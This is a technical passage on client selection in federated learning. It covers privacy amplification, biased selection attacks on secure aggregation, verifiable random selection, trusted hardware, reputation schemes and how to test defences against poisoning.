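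Suppose a client takes part with probability $q$, and observers don't know whether it did. Let $P_1$ be the probability of some result if the client trains and $P_0$ the probability if it doesn't. Since $P_1$ is at most $e^\varepsilon P_0$,

$$\frac{qP_1+(1-q)P_0}{P_0} \le 1+q(e^\varepsilon-1)$$

The guarantee for that round therefore improves from $\varepsilon$ to

$$\varepsilon' = \ln\big(1+q(e^\varepsilon-1)\big)$$

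The next table uses $\varepsilon=1$. Clients A and F come from the earlier selection example, with chances proportional to their trust scores.

| How the server chooses | Chance of taking part | $\varepsilon'$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 10,000 clients at random | 1% | 0.017 |
| By trust, client F | 17% | 0.26 |
| By trust, client A | 82% | 0.88 |
| Always the highest scores, client at the top | 100% | 1 |

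Choosing clients by trust makes $q$ large for those the server prefers, whereas random selection keeps it small for everyone, so the most trusted clients get the least privacy. *VARS-FL* fills most places by rank and the rest at random, so only the random places benefit from the formula. For example, if two of ten places were random and there were 100 clients, the top eight would be certain to take part and the other 92 would each have a 2.2% chance.

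The formula also requires the selection to be secret. Anyone who can see the trust scores, or knows that a client passed the threshold, can predict who will take part. The server knows whom it invited, so the extra privacy protects only against outsiders, such as other clients or people who use the finished model. But Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning*, show that when clients have large datasets, the result of training may reveal who took part.

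Another problem is that trust scores depend on earlier updates, and therefore on the clients' data. Whether a client takes part then reveals something about its data, which the formula doesn't account for. *Shuffled Model of Federated Learning* (2020) considers a simple procedure in which the server draws clients at random and each client then draws examples from its own data. This makes some combinations of examples impossible, so the standard result no longer applies directly. Even this procedure needed a new proof, so an operator who chooses clients by trust can't assume that the standard formula holds.

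An operator can keep part of the privacy benefit of random sampling by using trust only to decide which clients are eligible. If 80 of 100 clients pass and the server secretly draws ten of them at random, each of the 80 has a 12.5% chance of being selected and $\varepsilon'$ is 0.19, compared with 0.16 for a draw from all 100. The list of eligible clients must still be kept secret, and it still depends on past updates.

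Clients can also train on a secret random sample of their own examples, which works even if the server chooses the same clients every time. *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation* (2025) reports that this strengthens privacy when the sample is small enough, for example less than half of the data. Sampling protects individual examples, such as one patient's record, but doesn't hide that the patient's hospital took part.

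## Limiting the server's power over who takes part

Most of the schemes so far rely on the server to follow its own selection rule. A central server can crash, which stops training for everyone. It can also refuse a client for no good reason and offer no way to appeal, or choose participants in a way that exposes one client's data.

Backup machines solve only the first problem. Suppose a server is down 1% of the time, or 7.2 hours in a 30-day month. If an operator runs three servers that fail independently, and any two are enough to continue training, the expected downtime falls to about 13 minutes a month. But the operator can still refuse clients unfairly, even with three servers. To prevent unfair or manipulated choices, someone other than the operator has to be able to check them.

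### The biased selection attack

Secure aggregation protects a client only if enough of the other participants are honest. Whoever picks the participants can therefore remove the protection without breaking any encryption. Nguyen, Thai and colleagues (2022), in *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning*, call this a biased selection attack and describe two versions.

In one version, the server invites the victim together with clients it controls. In the earlier example with a total of 570, B and C could secretly tell the server their values of 120 and 90, and the server could subtract them to get A's value of 360. B and C needn't be real devices, because the server can invent clients.

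The other version needs no accomplices. The server runs a round with the victim, repeats it with the same group minus the victim, and subtracts the second sum from the first. Ordinary selection can leak updates this way over many rounds, as So and colleagues showed, but a dishonest server can do it in two. To keep the other clients' updates nearly the same, the server can send out the same model twice or wait until training has almost converged.

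Nguyen and colleagues tested the version without accomplices on 50 clients, each with about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. After 100 rounds with six clients each, the server recovered an approximate copy of the victim's model and used it to guess whether images had been in the victim's training data. The guesses were right 74.3% of the time overall and 92% for one class of images, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is a serious leak if the images are medical scans, since it can reveal that someone was a patient. The researchers didn't try to reconstruct any images.

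A dishonest server can unmask a client's update without controlling all the other participants. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) explains that secure aggregation gives each client a private mask in addition to the masks it shares with its partners. The other participants help the server remove the shared masks if the client drops out, and the private mask if it stays. The server can therefore remove all the masks by telling some participants that the client dropped out and others that it stayed.

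Suppose a round has ten participants, and the server needs pieces from seven of them to rebuild a secret. With four accomplices among the ten, it can split the six honest clients into two groups of three and collect seven pieces for each kind of mask, three from one group and four from the accomplices. In general, with $s$ participants and a threshold of $t$ pieces, the attack needs $2t-s$ accomplices.

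When every participant is supposed to add a share of the noise for differential privacy, accomplices can also weaken the protection by leaving theirs out. Jiang and colleagues calculated the effect for 700 clients, with 70 taking part in each round. With 40% of participants dishonest, the privacy loss $\varepsilon$ reached 11.8 after 50 rounds instead of the planned 6.

### A random draw that clients can check

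Nguyen and colleagues replace the server's choice of clients with a random draw. They use a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and that no single party can change without being noticed. They also use a verifiable random function, which turns a client's secret key and a public input into a number that looks random, along with a proof that anyone can use to check the number. A client can get only one number for each input, so it can't keep trying for a better one, and nobody else can predict the number.

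The protocol works as follows:

1. Clients register their public keys with the server. The server combines the keys into a single hash and puts it on the blockchain. With a million clients, about 20 further hashes are enough to prove that a particular key is on the list.
2. At the start of a round, everyone computes the same random value from recent blocks.
3. Each client applies its verifiable random function to that value. If 1% of clients should take part, those with numbers in the lowest 1% of the range qualify and send the server their proofs.
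4. The server puts a hash of the list of qualified clients on the blockchain and sends each client proof of its place on the list.
5. A client that qualified but didn't get this proof can submit its own proof to the blockchain, which forces the server to include it.

In the full protocol, the random value doesn't exist when clients register, so the server's accomplices can't test keys against it before registering. In a simpler scheme that calculated the selection directly from the public keys and the round number, they could register last and try one key after another until the result suited them.

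The computation is quick. With a million clients, the server takes 5.8 seconds per round to check the proofs, and each client takes 0.031 seconds. Disputes are more expensive, with a reported average of 210,000 units of gas (the unit in which blockchains charge for computation) per client over 1,000 rounds. A client qualifies about ten times in those rounds, and the average assumes that it disputes 1% of those cases. A single dispute therefore uses about 2.1 million units, roughly a hundred times as much as a simple payment on Ethereum, so a phone's owner is unlikely to pay for one to get a place in a single round.

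Random selection also protects small federations less well. Suppose 90 of 100 clients are honest and each client has a 10% chance of selection. The chance that a round includes exactly one honest client is

$$90 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{89} \approx 0.08\%$$

Over 1,000 rounds, there is about a 53% chance that this happens at least once, and when it does, the server can work out that client's update. Cancelling any round with fewer than five participants reduces the chance to about 1%. With a million clients, there is almost no risk.

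The server still controls registration. If it leaves an honest client off the original list, that client can't qualify and has nothing to dispute. It can also register thousands of invented clients. The random draw therefore depends on an identity check that the server doesn't control.

### Combining random selection with trust

Verifiable random selection also stops an honest server from choosing clients by trust. *Mitigating Bias in Client Selection for Federated Learning Using Verifiable Random Functions* recommends the same cryptographic tool, so its approach has the same trade-off. One solution is to let the server exclude some clients and then draw the participants at random from the rest. Lotto does this while limiting how far a dishonest server can abuse the exclusions.

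Jiang and colleagues assume that the server may break any rule and collude with any number of clients, but they rely on an independent key authority to register identities and create the clients' keys. In each round, every client applies its verifiable random function to the round number to see whether it is a candidate. The threshold is set to produce about 30% more candidates than places, in case too few respond. The server is supposed to fill the places at random from these candidates. The participants then check one another's proofs, the size of the round and the stated size of the population. They also compare signed copies of the participant list and stop if anything doesn't match.

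For example, suppose a server needs 200 participants from 200,000 clients and secretly controls 1,000 of the clients. If it could choose freely, it could fill every place with accomplices. Under Lotto, each accomplice becomes a candidate with probability $q = 1.3 \times 200/200{,}000 = 0.0013$. The chance that more than $k$ of the $c$ accomplices get in is at most

$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{c}{i}q^i(1-q)^{c-i}$$

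An average of 1.3 accomplices become candidates in each round. There are none in 27% of rounds and three or more in 14%. The chance of more than ten is about 1.3 in ten million per round, or one in 7,700 over 1,000 rounds. This bound holds even if the server discards only honest candidates.

That allowance gives the server about 260 candidates for 200 places, so it can drop around 60 of its choosing. It could drop the same hospital every time that hospital qualifies. Lotto limits how many accomplices the server can bring in, but it doesn't guarantee an honest client a place. The blockchain protocol protects honest clients better because a qualified client can join even if the server tries to exclude it.

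To take client quality into account, the server first excludes a fraction $d$ of the population. In the worst case, it excludes only honest clients, so a dishonest share $p$ grows to

$$\frac{p}{1-d}$$

If 5% of clients are dishonest, excluding 20% of the population raises their share to at most 6.25%, and excluding 75% raises it to at most 20%. Clients enforce the limit on exclusions by refusing to take part if the remaining population is too small. They can't check whether the server excluded the worst clients. An operator could therefore exclude clients by trust score, but a client with a good score would have no proof that the server treated it fairly.

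Jiang and colleagues excluded clients that ranked in the bottom 20% on either speed or usefulness of data, and did not exclude any for low trust. Because the two measures were independent, this removed about 36% of clients, and a dishonest server could raise its accomplices' share by a factor of 1.56. Training reached its target accuracy 1.6 to 3.0 times as fast as with random selection, and at least as fast as with Oort, which picks the highest-ranked clients without protecting against a dishonest server. In tests with random selection among 100 to 700 clients, Lotto lengthened rounds by up to about 10% and added less than 1% to network traffic. Participants took up to 40% more time on a round, though much of this overlapped with the server's work.

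*AdRo-FL* (2025) also aims to let a server choose clients by their usefulness while blocking biased selection. Any such scheme must decide who measures usefulness. The server can favour its accomplices if it does the measuring, but if clients report their own usefulness, accomplices can lie or earn a high rating honestly by buying faster computers. Defending against a manipulative server also doesn't replace checking the clients.

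### Trusted hardware at the server

A server can run the selection rule inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. Clients can use attestation to check which program runs there. In principle, the program could apply any rule, including one based on trust scores.

But the machine's owner still controls which messages reach the protected program, and can restart the program from an old saved state. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how both powers undermine the choice of clients. In its example, a server is supposed to choose 50 of 100 clients at random to train an image classifier. The attacker excludes 25 clients with pictures of trucks and fills the 50 places from the other 75. The resulting model is bad at recognising trucks, although the protected program ran exactly as written.

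Wu and colleagues suggest that the attacker can restart the program until it gets the draw it wants. This works for excluding a single client, which takes two draws on average. Excluding five particular clients takes about 36. But a random draw of 50 misses all 25 truck clients only about once in two billion attempts. The attacker can much more easily accept the draw and block the truck clients' updates. A typical round would include about 12 or 13 of these clients, so blocking them leaves 37 or 38 updates, and many systems accept a round with some updates missing.

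Restarting the program can also expose a client's update. Suppose four equally weighted clients send updates that average 0.6. The attacker restarts the program, blocks one client's message and gets an average of 0.5 from the other three. The blocked client's update must be $4 \times 0.6 - 3 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. This is more exact than the biased selection attack because the other clients' updates are identical both times.

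A similar attack works on Krum, which returns one client's update unchanged. The attacker removes one client at a time until the result changes, which shows whose update it was, and then repeats the process with the rest. For 50 clients, this takes at most $49+48+\dots+1 = 1{,}225$ attempts, because the attempts for successive clients add up. Wu and colleagues multiply them instead and get a maximum of $(k-1)!$ for $k$ clients. That many attempts would be infeasible for 50 clients, so the attack is far more practical than their paper suggests.

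DIST-FL replaces the single server with $2f+1$ servers, each with trusted hardware, and tolerates up to $f$ dishonest ones. The servers record each random draw and each new model in a shared append-only log, so a restarted server can't secretly repeat a step. Clients send each update to several servers so that a single server can't block it. The server leading the round announces which updates it has received, and the others send it any that are missing. The leader may combine the updates only after at least $f+1$ servers, itself included, have confirmed the list. With five servers, two of them dishonest, any three confirmations include at least one from an honest server.

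On CIFAR-10, the attack on truck clients reduced accuracy on trucks to 12.5% with one protected server, but accuracy was 84.0% with DIST-FL. In another test, the attacker cut each round from 50 updates to 20. Accuracy was 72% with one server and 86.6% with DIST-FL. The 86.6% figure calls for some caution because it is identical to the accuracy Wu and colleagues report for a different set-up with no attack.

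Training converged in about 2,350 seconds with DIST-FL and 1,210 seconds with one protected server, with almost the same final accuracy. The extra time comes mainly from coordination between the servers. Wu and colleagues also describe a faster mode in which the lead server doesn't wait for missing updates, but this mode protects less against exclusion.

The guarantee assumes that attackers can't read protected memory and that most servers are honest. Five servers owned by one company don't provide an honest majority if the company is dishonest, so hospitals or other independent organisations should run them. DIST-FL protects only clients that the rule has selected. If the rule relies on a false trust score, honest servers will all reach the same wrong decision.

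### Peers that score one another

A federation can also do without a central server and let its members judge one another. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, every newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5, so nobody has to assign the first score. After each round, at least three other nodes test every update on separate parts of a public set of 5,000 images. If most of these nodes find that the update improves the model, its sender gets a good verdict.

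The evaluators can collude. If the system picks three evaluators at random, malicious nodes have a majority in about 10% of cases when 20% of all nodes are malicious, and in about 35% when 40% are. A malicious majority can approve an accomplice's update or reject an honest one. The system looks for pairs of nodes that vote alike suspiciously often and lowers their reputations. But honest evaluators may make the same mistakes because they run the same software, so they can lose reputation too.

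The system is less decentralised than it sounds, because the node that starts a round chooses the participants from the nodes it knows, using the weighted score described earlier. The other nodes vote on the finished model, but not on who trained it. A node that its peers repeatedly pass over cannot appeal.

Fake identities are another problem. Votes are weighted by reputation, and a newcomer's reputation of 0.5 gives it 59% of the voting power of an established honest node, which has about 0.85. With 1,000 honest nodes, about 840 newcomers could block the 67% majority needed to accept a model. To make this harder, the system keeps newcomers out of the most important votes for 100 cycles. In a test with 300 fake nodes, the network made the right decision on 84.2% of proposed models, compared with 62.8% when newcomers had to solve a computing puzzle to join and 47.6% when votes depended on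 a fixed initial stake.

When 20% of candidates were unreliable and sent wrong updates 40% of the time, choosing participants partly by reputation raised the share of successful rounds to 91.9%, compared with 71.8% for random selection and 83.1% for selection by hardware alone. Most of the results come from single runs, and reputations took about 50 rounds to separate good nodes from bad ones.

Tracking reputations adds only about 2.5 megabytes of traffic per node over 100 rounds, and a vote on a model takes 2 to 4 seconds. The larger drawback is reduced privacy, because evaluators must see individual updates and other nodes can see reputations and participation histories. Nodes add noise during training, but the guarantee for the most frequently chosen node is weak, at $\varepsilon = 14.7$. By the definition of differential privacy, one training example could then change the probability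 of a result by a factor of over two million.

### Reputation on a blockchain

A blockchain can stop a server from secretly changing an old score, but it can't correct a score that was false when it was recorded. In *Security and Verifiability in Federated Learning*, Ghanta, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which hospitals train a model to recognise brain tumours. A certificate authority decides which hospitals may join. Each hospital then reports its model's accuracy on its own test data, and the server turns these reports into reputations. The reputations determine how much weight a hospital's update gets and how many votes it has on new blocks, but not who takes part. The certificate authority therefore has the power a central server would otherwise have to exclude hospitals.

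Clients can effectively set their own scores because they supply the test data. They must provide a zero-knowledge proof of their reported accuracy, which Ghanta and colleagues claim proves honest training, but the proof covers only the model's answers on that data. A malicious hospital could relabel its images to match its model's answers and truthfully prove an accuracy of 100%.

The voting rule also exaggerates small differences. It gives each client ten, five or one votes, depending on how many standard deviations its reputation is above or below the average. Suppose five honest hospitals start with equal reputations and report accuracies of 94.0, 94.1, 94.2, 94.3 and 94.4%. They get one, one, five, ten and ten votes. The top two hold 20 of the 27 votes, so together they can outvote the other three, although their models are hardly better.

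The blockchain permanently stores each client's identifier, the rounds it joined, timestamps, and a signature and hash for each update, so it preserves the participation history that a privacy-conscious server would delete. The encrypted updates are stored on a separate file network. As the scheme is described, the key that every client uses to decrypt the shared model also decrypts the other clients' updates, so a server that colludes with one client could read every update.

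Each proof takes about six minutes to create, even for a small image network, and 0.12 seconds to check. Over the 20 rounds of the experiment, each hospital would spend about two hours creating proofs. Hospitals can handle that, but it would be a heavy burden for phones.

If an operator wants a tamper-proof record, it can keep the scores in an ordinary database and put only a hash of each entry on the blockchain. The entry should include a long random number, so that nobody can find the score by hashing every possible value. If the operator later deletes the entry, including the random number, the remaining hash reveals nothing useful. If a score was wrong, the operator can add a correction and delete the old entry.

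### Published criteria, expiry, appeal and audit

Many federations will keep a central server because it is simpler. To limit the server's power, the operator should publish which kinds of evidence count and the consequence of each, then keep these rules fixed for a stated number of rounds. Publishing a filter's exact limits is riskier, because attackers who know that the server rejects updates beyond a distance of 2.5 can aim for 2.4. The operator can instead give these limits to an independent auditor and publish a hash of them, so that it can't change them unnoticed.

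A refused client should receive a signed notice that includes:

- the version of the rule that the server applied
- the kind of evidence that led to the refusal, such as an expired attestation or several rejected updates
- the date when the refusal ends
- the steps for requesting a review

When a refusal expires, the server could invite the client to a trial round and test its update separately, without adding the update to the shared model. The client would have to agree to show the server that update without secure aggregation. In serious cases, such as a proven attack, the operator may need to refuse the client for longer, but it should still set a date to review the decision.

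The dispute step in the blockchain protocol comes closest to an automatic appeal. It works because the blockchain can check mathematically whether a client qualified. A low trust score can't be checked this way, so someone who doesn't run the filter should inspect the client's equipment and data and decide whether the client deserves the score.

Human review of every appeal is practical for 20 hospitals. In a federation of a million phones, a rule that excludes 5% would turn away 50,000. Even if only 1% of their owners appealed, reviewing the cases at 20 minutes each would take 167 hours. Phones therefore need automatic remedies for common problems, such as a new attestation after an update, with human review for repeated refusals.

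Clients can do some checking themselves, but they can easily mistake bad luck for unfair treatment. If the server is supposed to draw 10% of eligible clients at random each round, a client has a 0.5% chance of missing 50 rounds in a row. Among 1,000 honest clients, about five would miss that many even if the server followed the rule. With a verifiable random function, each client knows whether it qualified and can support a complaint with proof.

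An auditor can look for patterns that no single client could see. If the server breaks its own rule in 2% of refusals, a random sample of 150 refusals has a 95% chance of including at least one violation. The server should send a hash of each round's complete log to an outside party and let every client verify that its own entry is included, so that it cannot hide refusals from the auditor. The auditor should also compare refusal rates between groups such as city hospitals and rural clinics, because a server can follow its published rule and still shut out most of one group.

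## Testing a selection scheme and reading the published results

An audit can confirm that a server followed its selection rule, but not that the rule protects the model. To test that, the operator has to run the scheme against simulated attackers and compare it with simpler alternatives. Published tests often leave out the most useful comparison, between a filter alone and the same filter combined with selection.

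### Five arms with the same client work

A fair test has five versions, or arms, with the same clients, data and attackers. The accuracies in this example are invented.

| Arm | How the server chooses clients | Filter after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | No | 60% |
| Filter only | At random | Yes | 72% |
| Trust only | By trust | No | 66% |
| Combined | By trust | Yes | 73% |
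| Perfect knowledge | At random among honest clients | Not needed | 75% |

A paper that compared only the combined arm with the random arm would report a gain of 13 percentage points. Yet selection adds just one point to what the filter achieves alone. Each difference answers its own question:

- Filter only minus random gives the value of the filter by itself.
- Trust only minus random gives the value of selection where no filter can run, for example under secure aggregation.
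- Combined minus filter only gives what selection adds for an operator who already filters.
- Combined minus trust only gives what the filter still adds after selection.
- Perfect knowledge minus combined gives the loss from remaining attackers and wrongly excluded clients.

Most trust scores come from a filter's verdicts, so the server should still run the filter in the trust-only arm and record the verdicts. It should then average every update, including those the filter rejects.

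The random arm is worth testing because it resembles what many operators use. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 federated learning platforms and simulators and found that 11 listed no defence against poisoning.

All arms should get the same total amount of client work, including checks and trainings whose updates the server discards. Suppose the random arm trains ten of 50 clients in each of 100 rounds, or 1,000 trainings. If a trust scheme also trains ten clients per round but checks all 50 first, and a check takes 2% of the work of a training, the checks add the work of one training to each round, so the scheme can run only 90 rounds. Each arm should also be able to choose its round size, so that a scheme that filters updates can include extra clients to replace the updates it discards. The toy comparison in the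 MAB-RFL paper didn't allow for this.

A scheme can achieve higher accuracy than selection based on perfect knowledge of who is honest, because it can also choose clients with better data. Also running every arm without attackers shows how much of a gain comes from better data.

Detecting small differences also requires many repeated runs. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two arms with three runs each has a standard error of $\sqrt{1/3+1/3}$, or 0.8 points. In the four-pronged defence by Wan and colleagues, the smallest gain from selection was 0.57 points, averaged over three runs. If the standard deviation were one point, it would take about 25 runs per arm to distinguish such a gain from chance. Using the same random seeds in every arm can reduce this number.

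### What to measure

*Accuracy per unit of client work* is more informative than accuracy per round. *VARS-FL* reports up to 36% fewer rounds to reach 80% accuracy, but its clients hold between 426 and 5,152 examples each, so some rounds involve much more work than others. If the preferred clients had 30% more data than average, 36% fewer rounds would save only 17% of the work. The operator should plot accuracy against the total client work so far and compare how much each arm needs to reach the same target.

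*Attack success* for a backdoor is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. For an untargeted attack, it is the accuracy lost compared with the same run without attackers. Both can vary widely from round to round, so Chen and colleagues average them over the last 10% of rounds and also report the variation. Their printed formula adds up 11 values in a 100-round test but divides by ten, which turns a steady 50% into 55%, so an implementer should divide by 11. An operator who deploys each round's model should also report the worst round.

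*The malicious share among participants* is the number of times malicious clients train divided by the number of times all clients train. If it isn't clearly below malicious clients' share of the population, the selection rule isn't keeping attackers out.

Results should show *honest clients excluded* separately for each group, such as city hospitals and rural clinics, along with the model's accuracy for that group. Such reporting is rare. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that only 4% evaluated performance for individual clients.

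The measure *rounds until an attacker is removed* must include attackers that the server never removes. If one attacker lasts five rounds, another lasts nine and a third stays for the whole test, the average for the removed attackers is seven, which leaves out the third, the worst case. The operator should report the median, the number of attackers never removed and the number of malicious updates the server accepted from each attacker.

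Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to which clients are useful. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) scored clients in federations of four and 20 on their contributions to four qualities of the model: accuracy, fairness between groups, stability under random noise, and resistance to deliberately altered inputs. The four sets of scores were largely unrelated, and some clients that helped accuracy harmed another quality. A scheme that keeps the clients best for accuracy may therefore make the model less fair without the usual results showing it.

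### False alarms when attackers are rare

Suppose a check gives the right answer for 95% of malicious clients and 95% of honest ones. For 10,000 clients, the results depend heavily on how many are malicious:

| Malicious share | Malicious clients excluded | Honest clients excluded | Malicious share of those excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,375 | 375 | 86% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
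| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 1.9% |

With 1% malicious clients, the check excludes about five honest clients for every malicious one. With 0.1%, it excludes more than 50. If $p$ is the malicious share of the population, $s$ the share of malicious clients that the check excludes and $h$ the share of honest clients that it excludes, the last column is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)h}$$

At $p=0.1\%$ and $s=95\%$, the false-alarm rate $h$ would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the excluded clients to be malicious.

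Published detection rates usually come from tests with many attackers. *FIDELIS* (2025) reports a detector that was about 95 to 100% accurate, after enough local training, in federations of 50 to 150 clients with 25% malicious. If the detector were 95% accurate on both honest and malicious clients, 86% of its alarms would be correct in that test, but fewer than 2% would be correct in a federation with 0.1% malicious clients. Accuracy is also misleading when attackers are rare, because a check that admits every client would be 99.9% accurate in that second federation.

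A first alarm should therefore lead to a second check, not a ban. If the second check is just as accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it reduces the 509 excluded clients to about nine malicious and 25 honest ones.

Even so, the single check cuts the number of attackers from ten to about 0.5. In a federation of phones, losing 500 honest clients for this may be acceptable if those clients are a random 5% of the population.

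### How many attackers to simulate

The most influential estimate comes from *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021). Earlier work on untargeted attacks typically assumed that 20 to 50% of clients were malicious. Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that in a cross-device federation an attacker might realistically poison the data of up to 0.1% of clients, or control the updates of up to 0.01%. The second figure is lower because controlling updates requires breaking into the device.

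At their price of about 25 dollars per phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost 2.5 million dollars, plus the cost of engineers to keep the attack working. They add that someone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. This argument is convincing for criminals, but less so for a state or a competitor that wants to damage the model itself.

They tested these shares with plain averaging:

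| Task | No attack | 0.1% with poisoned data | 0.01% with poisoned updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence. That fits the results for poisoned data, but a loss of ten points when one client in 10,000 is malicious is a serious failure. Their case for simple defences is stronger, because existing robust ways of combining updates, including a plain limit on update size, kept the loss of accuracy below 1% in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

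The study covers only untargeted attacks, so it doesn't show that backdoors are harmless at these shares. It also assumes that the operator already has adequate protection against Sybil attacks, so the low percentages don't justify dropping attestation or registration checks.

Later work mostly agrees that tests assume too many attackers, but disagrees on what share is realistic. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) distinguish hijacked devices, which they put at under 1% of clients, from fake clients, which can exceed 10% where registration is weak (*Fake or Compromised?*). A federation built on insecure third-party software may face the larger share.

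Khan and colleagues found no effect on plain averaging in a simulated cross-device federation of 342,477 Stack Overflow users. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) reports negligible losses when up to 5% of clients had poisoned data. Even at 40%, the loss was minor if only a quarter of each affected client's data was poisoned.

However, *XFED* (2026) reports that an update-poisoning attack noticeably harmed a federation of 10,000 clients when 5% were malicious, despite a filter called SignGuard. The paper's measure of attack impact was 22.47 at 5% and 73.22 at 20%. Even 5% is 500 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for such attacks.

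Chen and colleagues make 1 to 10% of clients malicious and choose clients at random in each round, whereas many earlier tests guaranteed attackers places. They calculate that with 100 clients and ten per round, an attacker needs at least 71 clients to get four or more places in 99% of rounds. But an attacker may not need four places that often, and 20 malicious clients are enough to get them in about 11% of rounds. Chen and colleagues also put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at one in 100,000. That is right for a single client, but with ten malicious clients, the chance that at least one is present in each of the five rounds is about 13%.

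An operator should choose the share of malicious clients to test based on how attackers could get in. For phones with strong attestation, 0.01 to 1% covers the plausible range. If emulators can register, the test should include shares of 10% or more. In a federation of 20 hospitals, one malicious hospital is 5% of clients, so the operator should test with one and then with two or three.

Testing a low share of attackers also requires a large simulation. With 100 clients, the smallest share above zero is 1%. At a share of 0.1%, a simulation needs 10,000 clients to include ten attackers. If 100 of those clients train in each of 100 rounds, the test will contain only about ten malicious updates. The test would have to run many times to measure how often the scheme stops them.

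### Attackers that exploit the trust score

Most attackers in published tests misbehave from the first round, which makes them easiest for a trust score to detect. The test should also include four attackers that exploit how trust schemes work.

An attacker may send honest updates until it has a good record, then send malicious ones. The operator should vary the length of the honest period, for example from 5 to 50 rounds, and measure the damage in the first malicious round, before the score reflects the attack.

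To simulate a takeover, the operator gives the attacker control of a trusted client partway through training, leaving the client's data and record intact. The client's update history then looks like that of an attacker that behaves honestly at first and attacks later. However, a new attestation could reveal changed software on the device, so this test shows whether the scheme checks devices again after admitting them. The operator should also remove the attacker's control later and measure how long the client takes to regain its trusted status.

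For an attacker that registers under a new name after each ban, the useful result is the cost per accepted malicious update. If every new identity requires a 25-dollar phone and lasts six rounds, the attacker pays about four dollars per round, but with emulators it pays almost nothing. Mozaffari and colleagues describe an attacker that hijacks a few real devices and uses their data to generate realistic data for many fake clients, so a test in which returning clients send random numbers would be too easy.

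The last attacker knows the scoring rule and adapts to it. Wan and colleagues tested attackers with "full knowledge" in the MAB-RFL paper, meaning knowledge of honest updates and of the method that combines them. A test of selection should also give the attacker the trust formula and the threshold. Németh and colleagues warn, for example, that a rule favouring small updates could prefer a client that trains a backdoor with a very low learning rate. Pejo cites experiments that used poisoned data to manipulate the scores meant to measure clients' contributions. The attacker shouldn't see honest clients' current updates, though, because a real attacker would rarely get them in time, as Chen and colleagues point out.

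### The study that reports almost 50% fewer rounds

Thakur, Guzzo and Fortino (2024), in *Anomalous Client Detection in Federated Learning*, report that removing anomalous clients made training converge in almost 50% fewer rounds than with random selection on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Their test had ten clients, and they made two of them anomalous by adding small random values to the first-layer weights of those clients' models.

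After training, each client gets a score based on its model's loss:

$$A_c = \frac{1+\text{loss of client } c}{1+\text{lowest loss of any client}}$$

If the lowest loss is 0.2, a client with a loss of 0.5 scores 1.25 and one with a loss of 2.0 scores 2.5. Clients that score above a threshold can't take part in later rounds.

When clients had similar data, accuracy after ten rounds was 98.54% with this method and 95.12% with plain averaging. In the most uneven case, the figures were 96.45% and 86.04%. Plain averaging was the only baseline, so the test can't show whether an ordinary filter would have done as well. It also doesn't test selection before training, because a client must train before it has a score.

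The 50% figure is hard to check because Thakur and colleagues don't report how many rounds each method took to reach the same accuracy. They write that the model started converging after four rounds if it never included the two altered clients, but this describes the perfect-knowledge arm, not the performance of the score. For plain averaging, they cite other studies in which it took more than 100 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, which their own method didn't reach in its ten rounds.

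They don't count the work of scoring either, but this matters less because measuring the loss takes at most one extra pass over the data, and each client already makes ten training passes per round. If the method removed exactly the two altered clients after the second round, it would need 84 trainings over ten rounds instead of 100.

The threshold is a bigger concern. Thakur and colleagues suggest using the average or the median score, but some client is always above the average unless all scores are equal. If the server recalculates the average for the remaining clients and bans at least one every round, a federation of ten shrinks to a single client within nine rounds. The median removes clients even faster. The paper doesn't say which threshold the test used or how many honest clients it excluded. It also describes clients comparing their own scores with the threshold, so a malicious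 client could ignore the result.

### How other tests compare

The study by Thakur and colleagues has several weaknesses that Khan and colleagues found throughout the field in their survey of 50 papers. About 30% of those papers tested only on MNIST, which is so easy to learn that a model may resist an attack without any defence. About half used IID data, and about 40% used only simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. Only 24% tested a cross-device federation.

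The main selection schemes differ so much in their tests that their accuracies can't be ranked against one another:

| Method | Attackers | Clients | Data | Relevant comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | Two clients with altered weights | 10 | MNIST | Plain averaging |
| AFA | 30%, with random updates, false labels or noisy data | 10 or 100 | Four datasets, divided equally | Plain averaging and Multi-Krum |
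| MAB-RFL | 10 to 48%, including adapted attacks | 50 | CIFAR-10 with uneven labels | Plain averaging, Krum and DnC |
| Four-pronged defence | 30%, including colluding clients | 50 | CIFAR-10 | The same defence without selection |
| FLARE | 5 to 30%, including mixed behaviour | 100 | Digits, CIFAR-10 and house numbers | The same system without its three-part score |
| WAFFLE | 40 or 90%, with blurred or noisy images | 100 | Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | No detector, honest clients only, and Krum with and without WAFFLE |
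| *VARS-FL* | None | 100 | Network traffic (Edge-IIoTset) | Random selection, Oort and Power-of-Choice |

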